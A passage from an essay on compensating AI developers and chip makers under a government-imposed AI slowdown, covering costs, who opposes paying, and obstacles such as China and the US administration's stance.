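Chip makers would be much harder to win over. Three years of Nvidia's operating income comes to about $930 billion, and the government would probably owe the company nothing for a cap on sales. Letting Nvidia keep selling chips for uses the slowdown allows would make more sense than paying for its lost profits.

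Under a complete halt, the developers would again matter most, because they and their shareholders would lose the future they have been investing in, and no affordable payment could replace it.

### Who opposes paying?

Some of the people most likely to support a slowdown would dislike the payment. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the US government is already bailing AI companies out. It cites tax credits for data centres, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. "Bailout" is a stretch for subsidies to a growing industry, but campaigners who use the word for a loan would certainly use it for a payment to close data centres.

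Bernie Sanders has proposed the opposite of compensation, a possibly unconstitutional plan to take half of the largest AI developers' stock. Voters who agree with him that these companies used other people's work without paying for it are unlikely to support giving them public money. They could also ask why the government should compensate companies for a new rule when it rarely compensates people harmed by the lack of one.

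A compromise would be to pay companies in exchange for shares, as the US government did when it rescued banks in 2008. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the Trump administration has already acquired a stake in the chip maker Intel and has considered stakes in AI companies. Shares would let the public benefit if AI later made huge profits, but they would also give the government a financial reason to end the slowdown early.

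MIRI objects that companies should not have a say at all. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan that fails if Sam Altman refuses "is no plan at all". If he tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft might replace him, and if OpenAI did close, its competitors would carry on.

This is a good argument against a voluntary buyout, especially one in which a single company can hold out. It is much weaker against a compulsory law that also pays owners, because no company could refuse to stop and the payment would serve only to reduce opposition in the legislature and the courts. MIRI seems to accept this in one case, since its draft treaty suggests compensating owners if the government buys their chips.

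Americans generally lean towards slower AI development. According to 龙, Huang praised Trump for backing data centres when polls showed mostly opposition. Public support for a slowdown weakens the case for paying owners, because a law that most voters want may pass without the owners' consent. But agreeing with a pollster takes little commitment, and popular reforms often fail when opponents care more about them than supporters do. Voters who want slower development may also be unwilling to pay AI companies for it.

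### Obstacles that money does not remove

Compensating American owners would not stop China from continuing to develop AI. Amodei says democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. Parekh reports that Amodei would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on the theft of model weights. According to Parekh, Amodei expects this to work for three to five years. These measures might make a domestic slowdown safer, but they could make China less willing to slow down too.

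*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes further problems with an international agreement, though Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. Any compute that escapes the rules becomes more powerful as algorithms improve, which would worry countries that don't trust each other. If they wanted safety research to continue and development to resume later, they might also have to share secret algorithms. He also worries that an agreement could concentrate power over AI in very few hands.

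Some of the people in charge also want things that money can't replace. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A founder with that hope might slow down to make AI safer, but not in exchange for government money. Others may want to build superintelligence first, or to keep a rival from building it, and compensation wouldn't give them either.

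The US government may be a bigger obstacle than the companies. According to 龙, Donald Trump telephoned Huang during a conference in September, called fears about AI a hoax, and described data centres as the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. An administration that sees AI compute as a source of national power will not want to shut it down, even if every owner is willing to sell. If the same administration decided a model was a security threat, it could act quickly without the company's consent, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
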